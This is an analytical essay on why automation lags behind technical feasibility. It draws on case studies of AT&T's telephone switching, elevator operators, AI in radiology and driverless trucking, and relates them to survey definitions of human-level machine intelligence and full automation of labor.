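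Britain and Australia were about as slow to automate as the United States. Both opened their first automatic exchange in 1912. Britain closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia did in 1991. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so American regulation is unlikely to be the main cause of the delay. But all three networks were close to monopolies, so the comparison can't show whether competition would have sped up automation.

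### Why AT&T waited

AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and concluded that it would neither save much money nor improve service. Manual switching was already fast and dependable, and mechanical switches needed another decade of work to match its connection times and error rates.

A second obstacle was that almost everything else in the business depended on operators. The operator who took a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who were lost. Without operators, AT&T needed new handsets, new directories, new ways to handle emergencies and different accounting, and regulators had to approve any change in prices. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name followed by four digits, and they couldn't dial a name using only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. Subscribers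 also had to learn to dial, and some resented it, including the US Senate, which passed a resolution in 1930 demanding its manual telephones back.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show how such connections can make a cheaper machine unprofitable. Suppose that each of the firm's activities, such as billing, combines a task of its own with switching. Using a machine for either one saves α/2, and there is a further saving of β if people do both or machines do both. An activity that would cost 1 without these savings then costs

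- 1 − β if people do both,
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the switching,
- 1 − α − β if machines do both.

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the three costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating the switching alone makes the firm worse off, even if the switch is free. Automating everything would pay well, but only if the firm can afford machines for every activity. The model shows that this obstacle is possible, but it doesn't measure how large the obstacle was at AT&T. Since the switches also performed poorly until about 1917, it is hard to tell how much of the first thirty years' delay came from the rest of the business.

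Once AT&T had started, the main reason for further delay was the size of local markets. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and just over a billion for 45,000. Operators in a big city had to reach more switchboard positions, learn more exchange names and pass calls through more hands. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore treat the cost of manual service as roughly proportional to *Q*²/2. If a machine lowers the cost per possible connection from *c* to *c*′ and costs *F* to install, it pays for itself when

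(*c* − *c*′) × *Q*²/2 > *F*, or *Q* > √(2*F* ÷ (*c* − *c*′)).

Lowering this threshold from 45,000 subscribers to 1,000 would take a 2,025-fold improvement in the ratio of installation cost to savings. That exaggerates the difficulty, because a small exchange needs less equipment than a large one and operators handled only the calls people made, not every possible call. Still, larger cities did tend to convert sooner. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least begun converting, compared with 31 percent of those ranked from 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the smaller ones.

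AT&T's managers also complained about the supply and wages of operators, which made them keener to automate. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, and a 1930 company memo warned that AT&T would soon need most of the young women in American cities if it kept growing at the same rate. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women already had jobs were no more likely to convert. The share of young women working as operators did rise before a conversion, so the shortage seems to have come mostly from AT&T's own growth.

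Some exchanges may have kept their switchboards because the equipment had not worn out. Feigenbaum and Gross do not rely on this explanation, and it could hardly account for a delay of almost sixty years between Norfolk and Catalina.

### When switching became better and cheaper

For local calls in large cities, the machines came close to meeting the surveys' "better and more cheaply" test in 1917. AT&T's engineers had compared speed, accuracy and cost, and they expected automatic switching to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent. The machines had only recently matched human operators on quality, so a strict reading of "better" might put the date a few years later. Either way, at least 28 of the 89 years passed before automation was feasible by this test, so those years were not an adoption lag.

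The same engineers advised smaller cities with a single exchange to keep their operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) assumes that automation was profitable only above a certain market size, which fell as the equipment improved. The order of conversion fits that assumption. Cities that first converted between 1921 and 1925 had an average adult population of about 117,000 in 1910, while those that converted between 1936 and 1940 averaged about 9,000. However, the order would be the same if dial service was already worthwhile in small towns and AT&T started with the most profitable places. Without cost figures for each exchange, nobody can say how long dial equipment had been cheaper than operators in Catalina, which had about 2,000 residents, before it converted.

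Comparing similar towns gives a cleaner measure of slow adoption. Lawrence and Lowell are mid-sized Massachusetts manufacturing towns only ten miles apart, but Lawrence converted in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939. If the machines were worth using in Lawrence, they were probably worth using in Lowell at about the same time, so Lowell lagged by at least fourteen years. Preparing an exchange usually took two or three years, so planning explains only a small part of the lag. One pair of towns cannot establish a typical lag, but this pair shows that adoption could be delayed by more than a decade even when the technology was already proven nearby.

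Some very small exchanges automated first. Independent companies used Strowger's system in rural areas where they could not easily staff a switchboard day and night. According to a history by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, AT&T's local companies also used automatic switches as a stopgap in markets too small to justify an operator. Without the switches, these places would often have had no service at night. A switch could therefore be useful without being better than an operator, and these exchanges adopted automatic switching before it was feasible in the surveys' sense.

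The definition of full automation of labor (FAOL) also does not specify where, or on what scale, machines have to be cheaper than people, so forecasters who agree on the facts about a technology could still date its feasibility decades apart. Local switching qualified around 1917 if one large city is enough, but the date could be decades later if the machine has to be cheaper in every village. The definition leaves open whether the cost of redesigning the business, including new handsets and directories, is part of the machine's price or a cost of adoption. Counting it in the price makes the feasibility date later, while counting it as a cost of adoption lengthens the adoption lag.

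### What happened to the operators

Automatic switching took over one of the operator's tasks, connecting local calls, but operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. The network was also growing, and more businesses were installing private switchboards. As a result, the number of telephone operators in the United States rose from about 140,000 in 1920 to about 194,000 in 1940, when most of AT&T's telephones already had dials.

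To separate the effect of automation from this growth, Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that converted at different times. They dated the conversions using more than 26,000 newspaper pages and AT&T's records, then matched them to census data from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample has 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 converted before the 1940 census. Cities of this size usually switched all their subscribers at once. They compared the change in each converted city with the change over the same years in cities of similar size that had not converted.

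Feigenbaum and Gross report that the number of young women working as operators dropped by 50 to 80 percent after a conversion. The fall across all ages was smaller. In their paper on AT&T, they describe it as nearly 50 percent, but their estimate of −0.443 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to about 36 percent. Older operators lost fewer jobs, partly because the remaining work was more complex and suited experienced staff.

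The women who lost their jobs were hard to track because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a public genealogy website to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, and compared most of them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood. Ten years later, operators in converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those who were over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among the women still working, automation raised the chance of moving to a lower-paid occupation by about 10 points.

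Young women who reached working age after a conversion seem to have done better. Among women aged 16 to 25 in the group studied, the share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job hardly changed. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. The margin of error on overall employment is about 0.8 points either way, which is larger than the loss of operator jobs, so the employment figures alone do not prove a full recovery. The growth in other occupations makes one plausible.

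### Elevator operators

Telephone operators lost a large part of their work to machines, but the occupation did not disappear, and complete disappearance is very rare. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced what became of the detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away* reports that, of 271 occupations, only elevator operator had vanished largely because of automation by 2010. Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US* reports the same finding but counts 270 occupations.

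Bessen's count of one depends on a narrow definition of automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that another 32 occupations disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete. Boardinghouse keepers were among the 32, and telegraph operators were among the five. Customers stopped needing telegrams because they had other ways to send a message; no machine took over the operator's job. Counting all five obsolete occupations as losses to technology would raise Bessen's count from one to six, about 2 percent of the list.

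Bessen's count measures actual full automation, since an occupation stays on the list if even a few people still work in it. It is therefore good evidence that automation rarely eliminated whole occupations in those sixty years, but weak evidence about whether full automation was feasible.

Elevators also had a long delay. Fox News, citing the broadcaster NPR, dates the automatic elevator to 1900 and says Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with it. Passengers' unease explains the delay better than the kind of redesign AT&T faced, because running an elevator is close to a single task and little else in a building depends on who does it. Unease about the absence of a human operator doesn't count against feasibility as the surveys define it, so a wait caused only by that unease would be an adoption lag. But part of the wait may have been for a safer or more reliable machine,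 so fifty years is an upper limit on the adoption lag for elevators.

### Lags across many technologies

Long delays are also common for technologies other than telephones and elevators. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lags varied widely across technologies and countries, and they were shorter for newer technologies. AI may or may not continue that trend.

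Adding Comin and Hobijn's 45-year average lag to a forecast for FAOL, to estimate when labor will actually be fully automated, would be a mistake for two reasons. First, the lag starts at invention, so it includes years in which a technology may have been too poor or too expensive to be worth using, whereas usable machines already exist by the time of FAOL. Second, the lag ends when a country adopts the technology, but full automation in practice requires every employer to convert. That can take decades longer. AT&T had adopted automatic switching by 1919 but still had manual exchanges in the 1970s.

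## Radiologists and the difference between tasks and a licensed job

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Software has outperformed them on parts of this work in tests since 2017, yet the United States has more radiologists than it did a decade ago and still has trouble finding enough. Perhaps law, insurance and payment rules are keeping people in a job that machines could do. If so, radiology is a case of slow adoption, like Lowell's telephone exchange. Or machines may still be unable to do the job, which would be evidence that neither human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) nor full automation of labor (FAOL) has been reached.

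### Hinton's advice

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. His reason, quoted in The New Republic, was that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would "obviously" outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction about a task, reading images, from his advice about an occupation. The advice follows from the prediction only if reading images is most of the job and hospitals switch to machines soon after the machines are ready. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking purely about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

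The advice turned out badly for anyone who took it. Radiology training in the United States often lasts five or six years, so a doctor who began in 2016 would have finished around 2022, during a shortage. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, and average pay rose 9 percent in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025. It also reports 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days, and a 25 percent rise in caseloads between 2018 and early 2025. Training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

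Patients are also waiting longer, and Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) cites a finding that the time to interpret outpatient scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. But some of the evidence quoted against Hinton is about other jobs. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) points to a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, who take the scans that radiologists interpret.

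All of these figures measure demand for human radiologists. The population has aged and more Americans have health insurance, so that demand could have grown regardless of what machines could do.

### How much of the job is reading images

A 2012 study followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. According to Mousa, they spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and checking which scan a patient needs. Some radiologists also carry out procedures, such as guiding a needle or catheter using live images.

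The 36 percent figure is old and comes from hospital staff, so it is probably too low for many radiologists today. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a night shift, which left little time for anything else. Radiologists have also become more specialized. Half of US radiologists did no image-guided procedures in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026).

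### The best trial

The strongest evidence on AI in radiology comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

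| Outcome | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, before the next screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to check that AI support did not lead to more missed cancers. The limit, set in advance, was a rate of later diagnoses 20 percent higher than with two radiologists. The measured rate was 12 percent lower, with a margin of error from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the AI group stayed within the limit. Because that range includes no difference at all, the 12 percent fall could be due to chance, although ecancer presented it as an effect of the software. The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to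 be due to chance.

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes. This was close to the 50 percent maximum that the trial's design allowed, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. If the software sends a share *d* of mammograms to two readers and the rest to one, the number of readings falls by (1 − *d*) ÷ 2. MASAI is good evidence that software can replace most second readings, but it did not test software working unaided, which both milestones require.

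Software that reads mammograms alone may have stopped improving much, at least in its current form. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested two versions of one product on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. But both versions gave that score to only about 45 percent of the cancers diagnosed between screenings, where better reading might have helped most.

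### New hospitals and unusual scans

A tool can lose as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy at hospitals whose data its makers did not use. Mousa attributes this partly to differences in scanners and record-keeping, and partly to training sets that leave out blurred, dark or ambiguous images. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they make. Developers often don't look for such failures. Of the models whose number of test sites was reported in 2024, 38 percent had been tested on data from only one hospital.

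An earlier generation of mammography software helped radiologists less in clinics than in trials. In trials during the 1990s, radiologists who used computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on the image, did better than those who didn't. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the technology in 1998. Researchers later examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer than before.

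Some newer tools have done better on narrow tasks. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays that show nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a comparison with clinicians' reports on a set that included 37,048 normal X-rays. ChestLink cleared 9,821 of these, or 26.5 percent. It also cleared 426 X-rays that the clinicians had called abnormal, and 15 of those disagreements were clinically significant. That is a low rate of serious error, but the software achieved it by leaving most normal X-rays to radiologists.

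### Systems that may report without a doctor

Regulators have allowed a few systems to issue a result that no doctor has checked.

| System | What it may report alone | Where | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Diabetic eye disease, from photographs of the retina | United States, since 2018 | Adults with no earlier diagnosis; the software must reject poor photographs |
| ChestLink | Chest X-rays with no abnormal findings | European Union, since 2022 | Adults; a radiologist reads all other scans |
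| Vara | Clearly normal mammograms | European Union, since September 2026 | Organized screening only; at least one radiologist reads all other scans |

Ophthalmologists read eye photographs, so only ChestLink and Vara do a radiologist's work. Both are allowed to report only normal scans, so a radiologist still has to read any scan that might show disease.

The evidence for Vara's approval is indirect. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the company relies on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and those not using it found 5.7. The software never reported a case alone in the study, and the groups were not randomized because radiologists chose when to use it. Vara will return a clinic to full reading by radiologists if the software's accuracy there moves outside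 set limits.

American regulators have been more cautious about radiology. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a new chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth, but only to mark suspected abnormalities for a doctor, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). By June 2026 the FDA had authorized none of the newer models that draft the whole report, though some practices were already using them in approved research, according to Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026).

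### Which milestone each barrier delays

To get FDA approval, makers of assistive software, which a doctor checks, must show that it performs as well as tools already on sale. Makers of autonomous software must also show that it will refuse scans it cannot handle, such as blurred ones. If a product fails because it misreads those scans, that unreliability counts against having reached HLMI or FAOL. If it would pass but is waiting for a decision, the wait delays only actual full automation. The rule that makers need new approval after retraining a model also delays only actual full automation, because it makes products on sale lag behind the best available technology.

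The need for approval can also delay feasibility, because developers learn from use. Vara expects its certificate to allow larger studies of software that reports results on its own in ordinary screening, and these should help find the remaining errors.

A rule that a licensed doctor must sign each report is a legal barrier, so it delays only actual full automation. The rule also makes machines look less economical than they might be working alone. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check every mark it makes. A machine working alone would avoid that delay. But if many of its marks were false alarms, patients would need more follow-up tests, and the expense would count against the machine under the requirement that machines be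 cheaper as well as better.

**Liability.** Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts. Mousa reports that insurance contracts now often exclude diagnoses that software makes on its own, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Without coverage, a hospital can't afford to let software sign reports. The maker of IDx-DR got around this by promising to pay for damages caused by the software's errors when clinics use it as directed.

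Most of this barrier delays only actual full automation, but the cost of liability insurance may be an exception. If a machine and a group of radiologists make the same number of mistakes, the expected payout is the same, but a single software fault could harm thousands of patients at once, so an insurer would reasonably charge more to cover the machine. The surveys don't specify whether the machine's cost includes this extra premium. If it does, liability could also delay HLMI and FAOL, though only where the machine's price advantage is small.

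**Payment.** Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programs, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let software report alone would therefore save the radiologist's time but lose the fee. This rule is a barrier to full automation regardless of what machines can do. Payment rules can also encourage the use of machines. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with computer-aided detection, and by 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74 percent of US mammograms, despite its poor results in clinics. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Widespread use of a machine is therefore weak evidence that it works better than people.

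When a service becomes cheaper or quicker, people may use so much more of it that employment rises. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, and one Vancouver hospital found that within a year its radiologists became 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs. Waiting times for reports roughly halved, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

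A rough calculation shows when this could protect jobs. If reading takes a share *r* of a radiologist's time and the other work grows in line with the number of scans, automating all reading lets the same staff handle 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times as many scans. With *r* at 36 percent, that is 1.56 times as many, and growth like that of 2000 to 2008 would keep everyone employed. For radiologists who spend 90 percent of their time reading, demand would have to grow tenfold. The argument that radiologists are safe therefore depends heavily on the 2012 study, which may not describe the radiologists most exposed to automation.

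Growing demand doesn't delay HLMI or FAOL. As with the hotel receptionist, it protects jobs only while some of the work still needs a person, so it isn't really a barrier to actual full automation either.

### Was the job ever automatable?

Some hospital leaders think rules are the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but argues that AI is not ready to replace radiologists on any large scale.

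The evidence mostly supports the view that the job has survived because machines could not yet do all of it. Most radiology AI products on sale detect a single finding in a single type of image. About 60 percent of products are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, although those conditions account for a minority of scans. Even if a hospital bought hundreds of these products, it would still need someone to notice the findings they don't cover.

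General AI models could fill that gap, because one model can attempt any scan. Researchers at Ashoka University in India have tested them on a set of difficult cases called Radiology's Last Exam. In the first version, in September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83 percent of 50 cases correctly and the best model about 30 percent. On CT scans alone, radiologists scored 79 percent and GPT-5 scored 22 percent, according to *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that two months later a newer model scored up to 57 percent and overtook radiologists in training.

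The second version, from mid-2026, has 200 cases and also measures confidence. A confident correct answer earns full marks, a confident wrong one loses the same amount, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists in the number of correct answers. On the main score, however, the radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, got 758.

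Each of the 200 cases is worth up to ten points, and a confident wrong answer loses ten. A model that confidently gets 120 right and 80 wrong therefore scores 400, while a radiologist who confidently gets 100 right and admits to not knowing the other 100 scores 1,000. The penalty makes sense in medicine because an unsure doctor can ask a colleague or order another scan, while a confident mistake may lead straight to treatment. By this measure, the best models tested in mid-2026 were still worse than radiologists at reading difficult scans, so radiology did not yet meet the "better" part of either definition.

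These cases are unusually hard, so results on them are weak evidence about routine scans, where software is stronger. The models' raw accuracy is also improving rapidly, which suggests that this obstacle could disappear within a few years. Hinton's outer limit of ten years for reading images may prove to be only slightly too early.

Radiologists would still supervise scans, advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and the reading tests do not measure any of this work. There is therefore no sign that automating the whole occupation is feasible yet, and the past ten years should not count as an adoption lag. A lag may have begun for the narrower task of clearing normal chest X-rays, which ChestLink has been allowed to do in the European Union since 2022. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that one clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, which takes 110,000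 chest X-rays a year, has installed it. Norway began its first pilot only in June 2025, according to Oxipit (2025), three years after European approval removed one of the main legal barriers.

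## Truck drivers and electricians

Unlike radiologists, who work mostly with images and words, truck drivers and electricians work mostly with heavy or awkward objects, so a machine that takes over their jobs needs a body as well as software. Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) both include this physical work, but many newer definitions of advanced AI leave it out.

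### A milestone without physical work

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, asked a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record) when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI and reports the panel's answers.

| | HLMI and FAOL | The panel's AGI |
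|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Included | Left out |
| Whom the machine has to beat | "Human workers" | A professional at the 90th percentile of the occupation, as of 2025 |
| How much of the work | Every task (HLMI) or every whole occupation (FAOL) | At least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation |
| Cost | Less than human workers | Up to five times as much as human labor |
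| Availability | Feasible | On sale |

This kind of AGI could arrive even if no machine could replace an electrician. An AI accountant that cost four times as much as a human one would also count, but it would fail the cost condition for HLMI and FAOL. The panel's definition is stricter in other ways, since the system has to be on the market and beat very good professionals.

The median expert's date was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. On that condition, the experts put the chance of AGI at 50 percent before 2050 and 75 percent before 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives overall chances of 40 and 60 percent, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

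The panel's date of 2050 is slightly later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, even though a definition without physical work might be expected to produce earlier dates. The two groups are different, and the panel was forecasting when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. Robotics specialists do not seem to have thought that physical work adds much delay either. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh with an almost identical HLMI question, in which the median date was 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for other AI experts.

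### Trucks without drivers

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave truck driving an even chance of being automatable by 2027, and estimates for this job were similar across regions. Those who had studied in Asia put it 10.2 years away, those who had studied in North America 10.6 and those who had studied in Europe 13.2. For surgeons, the Asian and North American estimates were almost ten years apart. In the paper's introduction, Grace and colleagues also made a claim about adoption, writing that self-driving technology "might replace millions of driving jobs over the coming decade", a period that has now ended.

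Aurora, based in Pittsburgh, is the leading driverless trucking company on American highways. Aurora (2025) announced regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which had made the trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer back in the cab. Aurora then bought trucks from another manufacturer, International, and in July 2026 launched a second generation that needs no person aboard, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026).

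Kodiak, Aurora's main rival, first removed people from trucks that haul sand for oil and gas drilling, away from the interstates. Heavy Duty Trucking reported in late 2025 that one customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, was running ten of these trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Kodiak still had an observer aboard on the highway from Dallas to Houston in September 2026, though the company said the observer did not have to take control. Volvo plans to begin driverless operations in early 2027.

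| Operator | Where | Person aboard | Last reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Highways in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona | Not needed in its newest trucks | 25 trucks in July 2026, a handful of them the newest kind |
| Kodiak, industrial sites | Sand hauling for Atlas | None | 10 trucks in late 2025 |
| Kodiak, highways | Dallas–Houston | Observer, until the end of 2026 if plans hold | Not stated |
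| Aurora and Kodiak, California | Test drives | Safety driver, by law | A handful of Kodiak's trucks |

The fleet count of 25 comes from Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) quotes him as expecting "a couple of hundred" by the end of the year. Aurora had set a similar target in its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). If each truck covers twice the distance that a human driver can, 200 trucks would do the driving of about 400 people, which is far from millions of jobs.

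### Safety and cost

Aurora's trucks had covered almost 440,000 driverless miles before the July launch, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. Aurora calls a truck driverless even when an observer is aboard, so there was probably a person in the cab for many of those miles. The company's ten routes, counting each direction separately, link Dallas with Houston and Laredo, Fort Worth with El Paso and Phoenix, and El Paso with Phoenix. *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* reports that the trucks now run at night and in fog.

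Aurora (2026) reports no collisions that it attributes to its driving system in 440,000 miles. That is a good start, but the distance is too short to establish that the trucks are safer than human drivers. If crashes happen at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*λn*), which falls to 5 percent when *λ* is about 3 ÷ *n*. A clean record over 440,000 miles therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate worse than one crash in about 147,000 miles. Large trucks in the United States have roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so it would take about 200 million miles without one to show by this method that driverless trucks have a lower rate. Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing their rates would take fewer miles.

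The machine also has to be cheaper than a human driver. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that Aurora aims to earn more than $2 a mile when it supplies the whole service, including the truck and insurance. Its target is more than $0.85 a mile when the customer owns the truck and pays only for the driving system. *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles*, an investment site's summary, puts a human driver at roughly $1.00 a mile. At those rates, a customer who owns the truck would save at most 15 cents a mile, or $15,000 a year on a truck that covers 100,000 miles, minus whatever it pays people to do the rest of the driver's job.

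A bigger saving may come from running the truck for longer. American rules allow a person to drive for at most 11 hours before a ten-hour rest. Aurora expects about $80 million a year in revenue from 200 trucks. At $2 a mile, that is 40 million miles, or 200,000 per truck, compared with perhaps 100,000 for a lone human driver.

A target price can differ from the actual cost. Transport Topics reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Aurora took in $2 million and lost $270 million, including $211 million spent on research and development. At that rate, research would cost about $21 a mile if spread over 40 million miles a year, but less than a third of a cent a mile if spread over the 300 billion miles that three million trucks might drive. Whether the machine is "cheaper" therefore depends heavily on how many are in use.

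### The rest of the driver's job

Besides driving, truck drivers inspect the vehicle, couple trailers, secure loads, refuel, sign for deliveries and deal with breakdowns. Aurora has separated this work from the driving. If something goes wrong, the truck pulls over, and if a tire has blown, the company sends someone. On longer routes, a roadside specialist sometimes rides in the back seat. Aurora says these specialists do not monitor the driving, according to Transport Topics, but those trips still have a worker in the cab.

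Some of these duties could disappear without a machine taking them over. A depot can have one mechanic inspect fifty trucks, and software can replace a paper delivery note. The need to secure odd-shaped loads is harder to eliminate. This duty matters most for flatbed trucks and least for the sealed trailers that suit regular routes between depots.

Even the driving was harder to automate than it looked. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, lists companies that shut down or gave up, including Starsky Robotics, Locomation and the trucking projects at Waymo and Uber. Highways are harder to automate than their dullness suggests. A loaded truck takes a long way to stop, so its software has to detect trouble much further ahead than a car's does, and its rare mistakes are far more dangerous. A disabled truck can also block several lanes.

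That last problem is partly legal. The rules require a driver to set out flares or similar warnings when a truck breaks down, which Paxton describes as a major issue for Aurora. If lights on the truck would warn traffic equally well, the rule delays actual full automation but doesn't affect whether it is feasible. If drivers really need a warning some distance behind the truck, the machine lacks an ability that the job requires, so fully automating the job is not yet feasible.

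States also differ on whether someone has to be in the cab. Texas lets companies run trucks with nobody aboard, and some were doing so in October 2026 (Mogg 2026, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*). California banned even the testing of autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 28, 2026. Its new permits require a safety driver and mostly keep the trucks off roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The Teamsters, the union that represents many drivers, sued in August to overturn the new rules, arguing that the state failed to study the economic effects or properly weigh the risk to other road users.

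California's requirement for a safety driver delays actual full automation but has no direct effect on its feasibility. Paccar's decision is harder to classify. The law allowed its trucks to run with nobody on board, and the software had not changed, but Paccar wanted to keep people in the cabs. The delay was an adoption lag if Paccar was being cautious about its reputation, but if it had seen a safety problem, the machine was not yet good enough. Aurora's later miles without a collision attributed to its system are weak evidence for the first explanation.

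By late 2026, machines could probably do one large part of a truck driver's job, driving between depots on selected highways in warm states. The job also includes city deliveries, mountain roads in snow and the physical work at each end of the trip. The 2016 forecast of 2027 looks roughly right for the highway driving but too early for the whole occupation. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a later date for the whole occupation, in the mid-2030s.

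### How long it takes to replace the trucks

Suppose that all the technical and legal problems were solved tomorrow. The United States has roughly three million heavy trucks of the kind that pull trailers, and companies buy about 250,000 new ones in an ordinary year. If every new truck were driverless from now on, replacing the fleet would take

3,000,000 ÷ 250,000 = 12 years.

Factories cannot start by producing 250,000 driverless trucks a year. Roush, which fits Aurora's equipment, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. If total output is 1,000 in 2027 and doubles every year, it reaches 250,000 a year in 2035. By then about 255,000 driverless trucks are already on the road, and replacing the rest of the fleet at 250,000 a year takes until 2045.

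Two things could shorten this. If a driverless truck covers twice the distance of an ordinary one, 1.5 million trucks might be enough, and on the same assumptions the last would arrive in 2039. Owners could also retrofit trucks they already have, as Roush does with new tractors, though an old truck may lack the backup steering and brakes that driverless operation requires.

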